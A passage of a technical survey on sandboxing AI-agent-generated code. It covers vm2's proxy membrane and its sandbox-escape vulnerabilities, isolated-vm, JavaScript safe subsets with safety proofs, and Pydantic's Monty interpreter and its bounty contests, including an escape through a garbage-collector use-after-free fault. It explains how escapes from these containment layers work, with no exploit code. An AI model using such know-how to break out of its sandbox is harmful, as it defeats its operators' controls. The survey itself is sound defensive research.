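- A proxy stands in for the data source and refuses double-underscore attributes, and a timer stops programs that run too long.

The check rejected fewer than 1% of the programs that the model wrote, and the timer stopped fewer than 0.5% of calls to the data sources. For comparison, STELP refused about 2% of safe programs. A strict language evidently causes few rejections when every program does much the same small job. However, the 1% figure leaves out some failures, because DrugClaw blocks forbidden built-ins when the program runs. A program that called `open` could therefore pass the first check and fail later.

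A failed program also does little harm in DrugClaw. If the check rejects a program, or the program breaks a rule while running, DrugClaw calls the data source's ordinary retrieval function with the original question, so the user still gets records, though perhaps with less precise filtering. A general-purpose agent usually has no such fallback, so its engineers are under more pressure to loosen the rules whenever a useful program fails.

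The low rejection rate shows that the rules suit the task, but not that they would contain an attack. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the programs while trying to answer questions about drugs. Wang and colleagues added the proxy because a program might follow links from the data source into the host. But the proxy covers only the data source. The four modules, and the program's own strings and lists, are apparently still ordinary CPython objects with their own links, so a determined author might write a program that reaches the host without going through the proxy.

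## JavaScript: a proxy boundary that leaked and language subsets with proofs

In JavaScript, a proxy is an object that stands in for another object. When a program calls the proxy, or reads or changes one of its properties, the engine runs handler code that determines the result. DrugClaw puts a proxy around one host object, while vm2, an open-source library for Node.js, puts one around every object that passes between a program and its host.

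This is close to what Miller calls a membrane. vm2 has tried to build one for full JavaScript, with dozens of known failures. Other researchers removed features from JavaScript until they could prove what a program can reach.

### How vm2 separates a program from its host

cmdresearch's *JS Sandbox Fundamentals* describes the construction. vm2 first has Node.js create a new realm, which is a fresh set of built-ins with its own `Object`, `Array` and `Function`. Code in the new realm can't refer to the host's global names. But both realms belong to the same process, so objects in one can still link to objects in the other. vm2 therefore wraps each object that crosses, in either direction. It also replaces the function that loads modules, and rewrites parts of the program so that errors pass through a check.

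Suppose the accounting application hands `report` to a program in vm2. The program receives a proxy, and when it reads `owner`, the proxy's handler reads the real property and returns a second proxy. By default, the proxies pass on property reads and method calls, so the program can reach the account through the report and call `close`. To prevent this, the host's engineers still have to withhold the report and offer `get_total` instead.

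The proxies are meant to guard links that every JavaScript object, including `get_total`, has. An object links to a prototype, from which it inherits properties. The prototype normally links to a constructor, which is a function, and functions lead to `Function`, a built-in that turns text into executable code. That code runs in the realm that `Function` belongs to, so a program that gets the host's `Function` can run code with the host's access to files, credentials and the network.

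A single unwrapped host object, even an empty list or an error, can start this chain. Adding any ordinary host object to S can therefore add most of the host to the reachable set R. To prevent this, vm2 has to wrap every host object, including those the engine itself creates when an error occurs.

Haynes (2026), in *Heaps of Built-in's*, blames vm2's failures on a shared heap (the memory that holds a program's objects) and shared built-ins. The claim about built-ins is not quite right, because vm2 gives the programs it runs their own. The shared heap is enough to cause the failures, since it allows links between a program's built-ins and the host's.

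### Discontinued, revived and broken again

Researchers found at least seven escapes from vm2 in 2022 and 2023. After the last of these, in July 2023, maintainer Patrik Simek discontinued the project. According to heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*, Simek said the growing complexity of Node.js had become unmanageable and recommended the library isolated-vm instead. He revived vm2 in late October 2025 without a public explanation.

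The next critical escape, CVE-2026-22709, came in January 2026 and involved promises, objects that stand for a result that will arrive later. A program can attach a function to a promise, and the engine calls it with the result or the error. The Hacker News' *Critical vm2 Node.js Flaw Allows Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) explains that vm2 cleaned the values passed to these functions only for its own kind of promise, but JavaScript's asynchronous functions return the engine's built-in kind. Version 3.10.2 fixed this by adding the same cleaning for built-in promises.

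Twelve critical flaws followed in May, with severity scores from 9.1 to 10. The table sorts the records in The Hacker News' *vm2 Node.js Library Vulnerabilities Enable Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) by class. The sorting is approximate because several descriptions are only a line long.

| Class of fault | Records | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| A host object reached the program without proper wrapping, often through an error or a promise | CVE-2026-24118, 24120, 24781, 26332, 26956, 43997, 44009 | 3.10.5, 3.11.0, 3.11.2 |
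| The proxy layer mishandled an operation on a host object | CVE-2026-44005, 44006 | 3.11.0 |
| vm2's protective code ran code that the program had supplied | CVE-2026-44008 | 3.11.2 |
| The rules about modules had a gap | CVE-2026-43999, 44007 | 3.11.0, 3.11.1 |

The first class is the failure described above. In GCVE's *CVE-2026-43997* (2026), for example, the program could obtain the host's own `Object`.

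CVE-2026-44005 differs because all the program's objects were wrapped. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-44005* (2026), vm2 gave programs proxies for the host's shared prototypes and passed changes on to the real objects. A program could change what every list or function in the host inherits. The host would later run the altered version itself, much as n8n used a built-in that an expression had altered.

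Both module faults bypassed an explicit rule. CVE-2026-43999 resembles the numpy escape at Agenta because the allowlist could include a module that loads any other module, which made the other restrictions useless. CVE-2026-44007 involved an option that lets a program create further sandboxes. Sinha (2026) reports in *vm2* that a program could give the inner sandbox more access than the program itself had, even if the host had forbidden all modules. Version 3.11.1 refuses to combine that option with a ban on all modules. Simek still describes the option as an intentional escape hatch that untrusted code should never have.

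### Why the repairs did not settle it

GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists more than 40 entries for 2026. Some concern crashes or time limits, and many apply only if the host allows a particular module, so the total is not a count of escapes. Researchers were also searching harder, and GitLab's team used AI tools to find a flaw that GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* gives a severity score of 10. The vulnerable configuration came from an example in vm2's README. Version 3.11.7 stops the reported attack, but letting programs load files from too broad a folder is still dangerous.

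As with n8n, many of the flaws were gaps in earlier repairs. CVE-2026-24120 bypassed a repair from 2023. The repair for CVE-2026-44005 protected the prototypes of ordinary objects, lists and functions but missed those of typed arrays, which hold binary data. OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (2026) records another bypass, in which a check detected a dangerous function when a program called it directly but not when the call went through an extra layer of indirection. Version 3.11.6 fixed this flaw.

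vm2 also contains both kinds of filter. To save time, it skipped its analysis of the syntax tree if the program's text lacked a few keywords, and a program without them could reach one of vm2's internal variables. For modules, it keeps a blocklist of those too dangerous to allow. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47140* (2026) describes two that the list missed until version 3.11.4. Until version 3.12.1 the list also omitted the module that starts other programs, which is about the first one that an attacker would want.

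Changes in the runtime caused some of vm2's escapes, and this explanation is more convincing here than it was for n8n. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) describes an escape that worked only on Node.js 25, through WebAssembly. Two later escapes needed Node.js 26. An engineer who had checked every path out of vm2 could have become vulnerable just by upgrading Node.js.

Even perfect proxies would not make powerful functions safe. If the host allows Node's module for encrypted web connections, vm2 wraps the module as read-only, but the module's functions still act on the whole process. One flaw let a program see the credentials in the host's web requests. As with `compile` in pysandbox, the program holds no forbidden object, but a permitted function runs with the host's authority.

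The vm2 README now predicts that people will find new escapes and recommends stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources. It still describes vm2 as suitable for plugins from vetted authors when the host needs fast, direct use of its objects. Generated code could fit either category, depending on whether the model reads material that strangers can write. On November 4, a public forecasting model put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 1% for each of the three flaws that GCVE describes.

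### What a separate heap changes

isolated-vm runs each program in its own V8 isolate, the arrangement that n8n has adopted for expressions. V8 is the JavaScript engine inside Node.js and the Chrome browser. Each isolate has its own heap as well as its own built-ins, so no object in one can link to an object in another. A program can follow links for as long as it likes and find only its own objects. Its `Function` produces code that runs inside the isolate.

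The host then has to pass in anything the program needs. It can send the number 1,250 as a copy. If the program needs to fetch the total itself, the host can give it a Reference, which is isolated-vm's handle for a chosen host object and a capability in the sense used earlier. The host's engineers can list the References they have created, whereas in vm2 they would have to account for every object that the engine might expose.

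A Reference can still expose too much. According to GitLab's *CVE-2021-21413* (2021), a program could use one to follow the host object's prototypes and obtain a Reference to the host's `Function`. It could do this without breaking the separation between the heaps. Since version 4.0.0, a Reference exposes only an object's own properties by default.

The code that does the copying can also fail. In August 2026 the security company Endor Labs disclosed a critical flaw in it. *GHSA-864f-rcv7-6rh4* (Staicu, 2026) explains that this code is C++ with access to both heaps. It checked that some values had the right type, then read them again and used them without checking again. Reading a JavaScript property can run code that the program supplied, so the value could change between the check and the use. A program that held one Reference could corrupt the host's memory, and Staicu showed that it could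 redirect what the host ran next. Versions 7.0.1 and 6.2.0 prevent the program's code from running during a copy.

V8's isolation held throughout, so the fix was a single rule in one component. vm2 has no comparable component to fix, because its boundary runs through the whole language. isolated-vm has more than a million downloads a week, so its shorter record of vulnerabilities is unlikely to be due only to neglect by researchers. However, according to its README, isolated-vm is in maintenance mode, with no plan for a safer multi-process design.

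Passing only text across the boundary reduces the risk. Mastra, a framework for building agents, runs each model-written program in a fresh isolate and passes every tool call and result as JSON text. *SafeJS* (Cassou, Ducasse and Petton, 2013) did something similar in browsers, running each untrusted script in a worker, a background thread that could exchange only text with the page. The script edited a copy of its part of the page, and SafeJS checked each edit before repeating it on the real page. Both designs give up sharing live objects across the boundary, as pysandbox's separate process did.

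### What the safe subsets remove

A language subset aims to let a program share a heap with its host and use live objects directly, without the links that let code escape vm2. JavaScript is a better starting point than Python because its functions keep captured variables private. If `get_total` captures the report, a program that holds the function has no operation for extracting the report from it. The subset's designers still have to deal with the other links.

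Douglas Crockford created ADsafe for advertisements and other small programs on web pages. A checker reads each program and rejects it if it uses a forbidden feature, but doesn't rewrite any code. ADsafe bans most global variables, `eval`, `with` and a list of property names that lead to an object's internals. It also bans `this`, which normally refers to the object a function belongs to. When a function is called on its own, `this` can refer to the browser's global object instead, giving the program access to everything on the page. To look up a property by a computed name that isn't a number, a program must call a library function that checks the name first. The library also wraps the parts of the page that a program may use.

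Miller, Samuel and colleagues developed Caja at Google and described it in a 2008 report. Caja rewrites a program to add runtime checks, so it accepts more ordinary JavaScript than ADsafe does. It leaves out `with`, controls access to properties, and gives each program an imitation of the global object and the page. It also freezes the built-in objects that programs share, so that one program cannot alter what another program's arrays inherit. Google archived Caja in 2021.

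Hardened JavaScript continues this work in ordinary JavaScript engines. The host first calls `lockdown`, which deletes every property of the shared built-ins that is not on an allowlist and freezes the rest. It also disables the shared route to `Function`, so a program can no longer create code on the host's side by following an object's links. The host then creates compartments, each with its own global object that holds standard language features and whatever the host adds. Code that a program creates from text stays within its compartment. The host calls `harden` to freeze an object and everything it links to before handing the object over.

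Freezing an object prevents changes to its properties but not calls to its functions, so code given a frozen `report` could still reach the account and `close`. Hardened JavaScript makes a careful choice of starting objects effective, but the host has to make that choice.

The allowlist in `lockdown` also handles changes to JavaScript better. If a new version of the language adds a built-in, `lockdown` deletes it until somebody has reviewed it. However, some existing libraries fail under `lockdown`, especially those that modify built-ins, and generated programs that use those libraries fail too.

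### A proof that a program cannot reach the network object

A designer who removes features from a language still has to know whether enough are gone. *The Essence of JavaScript* (Guha, Saftoiu and Krishnamurthi, 2015), a corrected version of a 2010 paper, shows how to prove that a subset of JavaScript denies access to `XMLHttpRequest`. Browser programs at the time contacted servers mainly through this property of the global object.

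Full JavaScript is too irregular to reason about directly. The official standard defines `x + y` with a 15-step procedure. Guha and colleagues therefore defined a core language that fits on three pages, and a translation into it that covers all of JavaScript except `eval`. They checked the translation on about 5,000 lines of tests from Mozilla, and the translated programs gave exactly the same output as three existing JavaScript engines.

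A program counts as safe at a given moment if its next step does not read `XMLHttpRequest` from the global object. The theorem is that any program that passes a certain check stays safe for as long as it runs.

The check gives each part of a program a label, called a type, without running the program. Guha and colleagues started with one type, JS, for all safe expressions, and gave no type to any expression that reads a property. A program that passes this check can't read `XMLHttpRequest`, but it can't read any other property either.

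They then added a second type, NotXHR, for values that are provably not the text "XMLHttpRequest", and one rule for reading properties:

if e₁ : JS and e₂ : NotXHR, then e₁[e₂] : JS

A program may read a property of any safe object if the property's name is provably not the forbidden one. Joining two pieces of text gives a result of type JS, not NotXHR, because the pieces might form the forbidden name. The check therefore rejects property lookups that use joined text as the name, a trick that defeats a keyword filter.

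Programs do need computed names, though, and no checker can always predict them. So the subset replaces every property lookup with a call to a small function, `lookup`, that compares the name with "XMLHttpRequest" at run time. If they match, `lookup` returns nothing useful; otherwise, it reads the property. A further typing rule gives the name the type NotXHR in the branch that runs when it does not match, so the checker can accept `lookup` whatever names a program computes.

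Two lemmas complete the argument for the core language:

1. If e : JS, the next step of e is not to read "XMLHttpRequest" from any object.
2. If e : JS and e takes one step to become e′, then e′ : JS.

The first lemma shows that the program is safe at its current step, and the second shows that it keeps its type at the next step, so the first applies again, and so on for as long as the program runs. The second lemma needed two extra typing rules because, when a program passes the forbidden name to `lookup`, the unused branch briefly contains the forbidden read. The checker has to recognize that this branch will never run.

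The last step extends the result to JavaScript. For nearly every construct, the translation inserts the translated parts unchanged into a fixed frame of core code, so Guha and colleagues could check each frame once, with placeholders for the parts. If the frame for addition passes, any addition of two safe expressions is safe. The `with` statement doesn't translate this way, so they left it out. Direct property reads failed the check, as they should, because the subset replaces them with `lookup`. Expressions that add one to a property also failed, although the researchers believed they were safe.

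### The fault that the checker found

`lookup` itself has to be written in JavaScript, and the obvious version failed the type check. JavaScript converts a property name to text before using it. If a program supplies an object as the name, the conversion runs a method the program defines. The comparison would let the object through because it is not equal to the forbidden text, and the conversion could then produce that text.

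isolated-vm had a fault of the same class in 2026, where the program could change a value after the host's code had checked it. `lookup` is only a few lines long and looks correct, so a reviewer could easily have missed the problem. The checker rejected it because the translation made the hidden conversion explicit.

The repaired function accepts a name only if it is already plain text. As printed, it rejects numbers, so a program could not read the first item of a list in the usual way. A practical version would need a case for numbers, and its designers would have to extend the proof to cover that case.

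### What the theorem leaves to the host

The proof assumes that programs can get `XMLHttpRequest` only from the global object. If the host provides a library that keeps its own reference to `XMLHttpRequest`, a program might get that reference from the library, so the host's engineers have to examine such libraries. The theorem also doesn't restrict what a permitted function does. A host function that fetches any address on request would give the program network access without breaking the rule.

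The property is a blocklist with one entry. Guha and colleagues noted that a complete solution would have to block other ways to communicate, such as writing new content into the page. Browsers have since added `fetch`, a simpler function that does the same job as the blocked one. A program in this subset could use it today, and the theorem would still be true. The proof shows that no program can break the rule within the model, but someone still has to choose the right rule and keep it up to date.

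A rule based on references avoids this kind of aging because it depends on what a program holds instead of on a list of things to deny. Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly took this approach in their 2010 paper on when several untrusted programs on one web page are isolated from each other. Their bound on reach resembles Miller's. They defined a program's authority as the effects it can have on shared resources. They called a language authority safe if a program's authority can change only through interaction with another program, and that interaction can't create authority that neither had before. In such a language, two programs whose authorities don't overlap at the start can't interfere with each other.

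They proved that any language that follows the object-capability rules is authority safe, and that a subset based on Caja follows those rules. They also proved authority safety for a more expressive subset that doesn't follow them, so the capability model is sufficient for isolation but not necessary. The condition about overlap is hard to meet in practice, because two programs that can both change the same built-in already overlap. This is why Caja and Hardened JavaScript freeze built-ins before any untrusted code runs.

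### Checking ADsafe's actual code

The proofs above concern languages that researchers defined for the purpose. In *ADsafety* (2011), Politz, Eliopoulos, Guha and colleagues examined the code of an existing sandbox, ADsafe. Its safety depends on a checker that rejects forbidden features and a library that programs call to use the page. The researchers expressed the checker's guarantees as a type, then type-checked the library's source to see whether any program that passed the checker could misuse the library, for example to load new code or get direct access to part of the page.

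The attempt exposed faults in both parts. The checker banned certain names that the library reserved for its own use, but accepted them as quoted strings, so a program could build an object that the library wrongly treated as one of its own wrappers. Some library functions also didn't check that the values they received were of the right kind. The repairs are to reject the reserved names in quoted form too, and to check each value before using it.

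These are ordinary faults, and a patient attacker might have found them by trial and error, as attackers did with pysandbox and n8n. But an attacker who finds one gap has no reason to look for the rest. A type checker examines every function in the library against every program that the rules allow, so a gap that breaks the stated property makes the check fail even if nobody has thought of the attack. The developers can rerun the check after each change. vm2's developers have written rules for their code, but GitLab's list includes flaws where the code broke those rules.

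### What the proofs assume about the engine

All these proofs describe a model of JavaScript, which a real engine may not match. The tests that Guha and colleagues ran make a mismatch less likely, but 5,000 lines of tests can't cover every combination of features. The model also leaves out the engine's own memory. If a bug in V8 lets a program overwrite memory it shouldn't touch, the program can obtain a reference that the language's rules don't allow.

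The people who build and run V8 plan for such bugs. V8's documentation describes a protective layer that tries to confine damage to one region of memory, on the assumption that an attacker can already change anything in that region. Cloudflare's *Safe in the sandbox* notes that isolates should be enough to separate its customers' programs if V8 works as intended. As a further safeguard, Cloudflare assigns each isolate a random key, enforced by the processor, so a program that gets around V8's restrictions will usually fail to read another isolate's heap. Only about 12 keys are available, so two isolates will sometimes share one.

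## Monty: a new interpreter that starts with no access to the host

Monty is an interpreter for a subset of Python. Pydantic, a company best known for a Python library that checks data, wrote it from scratch in Rust, so the programs it runs never touch CPython's objects or the links between them. Monty starts with no access to the host, and the host's engineers add what a task needs. Pydantic introduced it in early 2026 as a reversal of the usual method, in which engineers start with a complete container or virtual machine and take access away. In the first public contest, someone broke out in under 48 hours through a fault in how Monty managed memory.

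Pydantic had also tried confining an existing interpreter with its tool mcp-run-python, which ran generated code in Pyodide. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026), a program could take over the surrounding JavaScript environment through the same kind of open bridge as in n8n.

### One program from start to finish

An example in Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, the documentation for a version from August 2026, has two lines. The first, `data = get_data(3)`, calls a function that the host supplies. The second, `data * 2`, doubles the result. Monty runs the program as follows:

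1. A parser taken from Ruff, a popular tool for checking Python code, turns the text into a syntax tree, and Monty compiles the tree into its own bytecode. If the program contains syntax that Monty doesn't support, Monty rejects it before any of it runs.
2. Monty's virtual machine carries out the bytecode until it gets to `get_data(3)`. It then pauses and gives the host the function's name and the argument 3.
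3. The host runs its real `get_data`, which might query a database, and sends back 21.
4. The virtual machine resumes where it stopped, stores 21 in `data`, doubles it and returns 42.

Monty's virtual machine has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection. When a program calls `open`, the machine pauses and sends a description of the requested operation to code on the host, which determines how to handle it. PyPy's sandbox also paused to send requests to a controller, but its developers had to redirect the many requests that a full Python interpreter makes to the operating system.

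The program holds only a stand-in for the host's function, and the host looks up the real function by name at each call, as Pydantic's *Worker execution* explains. If the accounting application supplies `get_total`, the report inside that function never enters Monty, so the program can't extract it as it could in CPython.

Because Monty starts with no access to the host, it can include features that other designs ban. n8n's Python filter blocks `open`, `eval` and `getattr`, while Pydantic's *Built-in functions* lists all three as available in Monty. Code run through `eval` gets only the objects and operations that the calling program already had. Using `getattr` to look up an attribute by a computed name is harmless if none of the attributes leads to the host.

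The host can also save a paused program in a few kilobytes and resume it later, for example after a manager approves a payment. The host has to protect the saved copy because Monty doesn't check whether anyone has altered it. An altered copy could have looser resource limits or request calls to host functions.

### What Monty leaves out

Monty rejects several kinds of Python syntax, including generator functions, the `del` statement and decorators on methods. It has no third-party packages. Pydantic's *Limitations* distinguishes standard modules that would breach the sandbox, such as those for network sockets and for starting other programs, from those that nobody has written for Monty yet, such as `enum` and `string`. Functions have no readable attributes, so programs cannot use those attributes to reach objects outside the function, as they can in CPython.

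Monty's support for Python is growing quickly. It did not support classes when Pydantic announced it. In August, according to Pydantic's *The Python Subset*, programs could import 13 modules and could not use `eval`. By November they could import 32 modules and use `eval` and `exec`.

Missing features may matter less here than they did for pysandbox's human users. In February the programmer Willison (2026), in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, argued that even the lack of classes was not a real problem, because a model that gets a clear error message will try another approach. An October benchmark in Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes* gives this some support. Eight models did long tasks, either with ordinary tool calls or by writing programs for Monty. Seven of them succeeded at least 92% of the time with Monty, and none did worse than with tool calls. But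 the benchmark doesn't include a full Python interpreter, so it can't show how much difference the missing features make.

Differences that cause no error are more worrying, because the model gets no error message to respond to. In ordinary Python, a class can define when its objects count as false. Monty ignores that definition and treats every such object as true, so a program can take the wrong branch and return a wrong answer. Pydantic documents each difference it knows of, but a model will probably write ordinary Python without checking the list.

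### What the host may add

With nothing added, a program can calculate, read the clock and get random numbers. Pydantic's *Security Model* describes what the host's engineers may add to that:

- Functions, which run on the host with all of its authority.
- Modules, whose functions also run on the host.
- Objects, each in a wrapper that lists the attributes and methods a program may use.
- Directories, which appear to the program under invented paths.
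- A handler for other requests to the operating system, such as reading an environment variable (a named setting, often a password or access token, that a process receives when it starts).

Unlike vm2's proxies, the wrappers expose only what the host lists. Pydantic's example, which resembles the accounting application, wraps a bank account so a program can read the owner and the balance and withdraw money but cannot call `close`. If a permitted method returns another host object, the call fails unless the host has supplied a rule for wrapping that object too. A program therefore can't go from the report to its owner and then to the account unless an engineer has approved each step.

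Monty's host code opens the chosen folder once and looks up every path relative to it, so neither a path that goes up through parent folders nor a link that points elsewhere can lead outside the folder. The host can also freeze the clock so that a program can't time its own calls.

Monty's restrictions do not make a powerful function safe. An early Pydantic demonstration that extracts prices from websites gives the program a function that opens any address in a browser on the host. Pydantic now warns in its security documentation that a function that fetches any address amounts to unrestricted network access. Even under Monty, a program could use such a function to reach internal pages, as in the request forgery in smolagents.

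### Three public contests

Pydantic invited people to break out of Monty in three contests called Hack Monty.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | April 2026 | End of May to early August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Top prize | $5,000 | $10,000 | Up to $20,000 |
| Main target | A secret in a file or an environment variable | The same | Any break through the interpreter's boundary |
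| Outcome | Escape in under 48 hours | No escape | Not stated |

In the first round, anyone could send Python code to a server that ran it with no sandbox except Monty. Pydantic counted almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses, and its bounty form received 65 submissions. Owen Kwan of Veria Labs won the $5,000 by running code on the host and reading the environment variable.

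Two users of Monty, Hugging Face and the software company Prefect, helped pay for the second round. Participants reported crashes and gaps in the resource limits, but according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, nobody read either secret and Pydantic paid no bounty.

In the third round, each connection got its own Monty process on a remote server. Pydantic's *Hack Monty* also invited reports of one participant's session reaching another's. On its product page, Pydantic mentions only that this round ran through August. The company had planned to publish version 1 after the round ended. It was testing a beta of version 1.0.0 in late September and released version 1.7.0, which it labels as stable, on November 24. The release suggests that Pydantic could fix any problems found in the third round, though that is a guess from the company's behavior.

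### The memory fault behind the escape

Rust's compiler normally prevents a program from using memory that it has already freed. It does this partly by letting code change a value only while no other code can use it. This rule suits Python badly because Python's objects often refer to each other. Applied directly, the rule would require exclusive access to all the connected objects to change one list. Monty could not then add one list's contents to another, because it would have to read one list while changing the other.

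Rust's standard library has tools that apply the rule to one object at a time. Pydantic decided that these tools would make Monty too complicated and too slow, so it wrote its own version using "unsafe" code, which relies on assumptions that the Rust compiler doesn't check. Pydantic's programmers documented those assumptions and tested the code with a tool made for the purpose, but they didn't account for possible bugs in Monty's garbage collector, which clears away unused objects.

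Monty frees most objects by counting the references to each one and freeing it when the count falls to zero. If two lists contain each other, their counts never reach zero, so the collector also searches for unused objects that counting misses. It starts from a set of "root" objects known to be in use, follows every reference from them, and frees whatever it did not reach. This is the same calculation as the reachable set, with the roots as S. Monty's set of roots was incomplete, so the collector could free objects that were still in use.

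One missing root was a list that Monty was in the middle of sorting. A Python program may supply a function for the interpreter to call during a sort, so the program's own code could run while the list was unprotected. If the collector freed the list at that point, the unsafe code kept using the list's memory, even if a different object now occupied it. This is a use-after-free fault, a kind of bug that attackers have long used to make a process run machine code of their choosing.

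The escape needed both mistakes. Pydantic says that without the unsafe code, the collector's error would almost certainly have caused only a crash or a wrong result. The unsafe code's assumptions would have held if the collector's roots had been complete.

Pydantic fixed the fault in version 0.0.16 by adding to the roots every object that the unsafe code relies on. It then audited the remaining unsafe code and said it was confident that Monty had no more memory-safety faults. That confidence seems premature, because careful programmers had already checked this code once and missed a fault. Pydantic also acknowledged that the collector's design still lets a programmer forget a root, and said it was looking for a way to prevent that.

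The host had given the contest programs no function that could read the secret. The starting objects and permitted operations were as intended, but the interpreter did something outside its own rules, which allowed the escape. Stinner's argument about the size of the trusted base therefore applies to new interpreters as well as to CPython. Monty's riskiest code is at least concentrated in a few places, and Pydantic asks reviewers to focus on two areas, the code that manages objects in memory and the code that confines programs to mounted directories.

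The copying fault in isolated-vm was similar. In both cases the trusted code let the program run in the middle of an operation, then continued as if nothing important had changed. Many operations in an interpreter can run the program's code partway through, because Python and JavaScript both let programs define what happens during sorting, comparison and conversion.

### A weakness that the host supplied

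The first round also exposed a weakness outside the interpreter. The contest server gave programs an imitation file system so they could read and write files without touching real ones, but it kept those files between requests. One participant wrote a fake secret to the path where the real one was supposed to be, and others read it and thought they had won.

Pydantic traced the problem to a component called OSAccess, which imitates an operating system for the program. The programmer who wrote OSAccess had misused it in the contest server, and blamed the mistake on its bad interface. Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE reported the weakness first and received $300.

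Monty ran as the host had configured it. The host had given every program the same mutable object, which violates Maffeis and colleagues' condition for isolating programs. On a commercial service, one customer's program could have read or replaced another customer's files. If the developer who wrote OSAccess could make this mistake, engineers new to it will too, and improving the interpreter won't prevent it.

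### What a bounty contest can show

An escape in a contest shows that the tested version could fail, just as a vulnerability record does. A contest also has a fixed target, known dates and a log of every attempt, none of which the n8n records provide. These details still don't establish a failure rate, though Pydantic came close to claiming one when it described a single vulnerability after more than a million attacks as a testament to Monty's design.

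The number of requests is a poor measure of how hard people tried. Each address sent about 2,300 on average, and many were probably harmless tests or slight variations produced by a script. Monty's source code is public, so a researcher could also find a fault by reading it and demonstrate it with only a few requests. A better measure would be how many skilled people studied the code and for how long, but nobody recorded that.

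Round 2 offered twice the money and lasted about two months without an escape. This is some evidence that the easiest faults to find were gone, but weaker evidence that none remained. Pydantic said before the round that 1.5 million requests had not covered everything an attacker could try. Someone who found an escape might also have kept it secret, since a working attack on software that several companies use could be worth more than $10,000.

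Hack Monty's rules limit what its results show. Pydantic paid nothing for crashes in the first two rounds, so participants had little reason to look for them. *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) describes a similar limit at Mozilla, which reserves its highest reward for attacks that take over Firefox's main process. Taking over only a less privileged helper process doesn't qualify. In the first Hack Monty, participants supplied any extra functions themselves and ran them on their own computers. The contest therefore tested an interpreter to which the host had added almost nothing. A company's host would supply functions that reach databases and customer accounts, and those would need separate testing.

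Test results also become outdated as the software changes. The version of Monty that people attacked in August had thirteen modules and no `eval`, and every feature since then has added code that could contain another missing root. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* argues for year-round testing over occasional snapshots. Sophos, a security company, has run a public bounty program since December 2017 and has paid for 1,343 of 7,091 submissions. Pydantic now also has a continuous program for Monty, which suits software that changes this fast.

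### Moving the interpreter into its own process

At first Monty ran inside the application's process, and Pydantic promoted this as an advantage because it needed no extra infrastructure. When Prefect sponsored the second round, it pointed out that an escape from an embedded interpreter compromises the host. By August Pydantic had moved Monty into a separate worker process. The current Python and JavaScript packages offer no way to run it inside the application.

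Crashes were the main reason for the move. For example, hostile code can exhaust the memory an interpreter uses to track nested calls, which may end the whole process. In its description of version 1.7.0, Pydantic (2026) now says that a Monty process can never be fully crash-proof against hostile input. If a worker crashes, the application loses that session and starts another worker. The application can also kill a worker that ignores its time limit. In May, Willison (2026) had a coding agent test Monty's limits on time, memory and recursion, and all appeared to work. But Monty doesn't limit time or memory unless the host sets those limits.

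A separate process helps less against an escape than against a crash. Workers start with an empty environment, so a repeat of the first-round attack would find no secret there. But a local worker runs on the application's machine with the application's operating-system privileges, as Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* acknowledges. Code that escaped into the worker could presumably read any file the application can. The description of version 1.7.0 says the application's process is "never at risk", which is too strong a claim for escapes, though reasonable for crashes.

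By default, one worker serves up to 1,000 sessions before the application replaces it, so a program that took over a worker could see what later users ran there. Pydantic advises giving each session a new worker when users don't trust each other. The application sensibly treats every message from a worker as untrusted, but the code that reads those messages is now part of the trusted base.

Pydantic's commercial version puts the workers in a container, which can run on a different machine from the application. Code that escapes from Monty then reaches an empty container. The article introducing Monty was titled "you probably don't need a full sandbox", and the company now sells the interpreter with operating-system isolation around it. Pydantic has a commercial reason to recommend this isolation, but its advice also agrees with what Coghlan said about planning for another barrier behind each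 barrier.

### Startup times

Pydantic measured how long it takes to get a new sandbox and then run ten short commands in it. The figures are the company's own, mostly from a laptop in September 2026.

| Setup | New sandbox | Ten commands |
|---|---|---|
| Monty, with workers already running | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Monty, starting its first worker | 5 ms | 0.4 ms |
| CPython compiled to WebAssembly | 16 ms | 180 ms |
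| Docker container | 195 ms | 700 ms |
| Hosted sandbox service (Daytona) | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
| Pyodide | 2,700 ms | 35 ms |

The first row overstates Monty's advantage, because its worker was already running while every other system started from nothing. In the second row, which is a fairer comparison, Monty is still about 40 times faster than Docker. In the ten-command tests, Monty kept variables between commands, whereas Pydantic's tests of the other systems reran all the earlier commands each time. An engineer could avoid most of that repetition by keeping a Python process running inside a container.

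Moving to a separate process also made Monty slower to start. The embedded version took about 0.004 milliseconds, compared with 0.8 for a worker that has been idle for a second. Few users will notice, because the language model takes far longer. In one of Pydantic's early examples, an agent that compared the weather in London and Paris took 9.1 seconds with Monty. Starting a Docker container would have added about 2% to that.

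The savings in memory and setup may matter more. A worker uses as little as 2 megabytes of memory before it runs anything, so one machine can hold hundreds of them, and installing Monty requires only a small package. These savings don't help when a task needs something that Monty lacks. For agents that install packages or run build tools, Pydantic recommends a container or a virtual machine.

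## TACIT: a type checker that tracks what each program may use

Monty controls which functions a program can call, but not what the program does with the results. If the host offers one function that reads a contract and another that sends email, a program can read the contract and email it to anyone. Odersky and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL built TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types) to prevent this. The agent writes its programs in Scala 3, and a compiler checks each one before it runs. If the types show that a program uses a capability where that isn't allowed, the compiler rejects the whole program.

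### Capture sets

A type tells the compiler what kind of value an expression produces, such as a number or a piece of text. Scala's experimental capture checking adds a list of the capabilities that the value may use, called its capture set. Suppose `out` is a file. This function takes some text and writes it to the file:

`(s: String) => out.write(s)`

Its type is `String ->{out} Unit`. The function takes a `String`, `Unit` means it returns nothing useful, and `{out}` is the capture set. A function that only counts the characters in the text is called pure because its capture set is empty. Its type is `String -> Int`, without braces.

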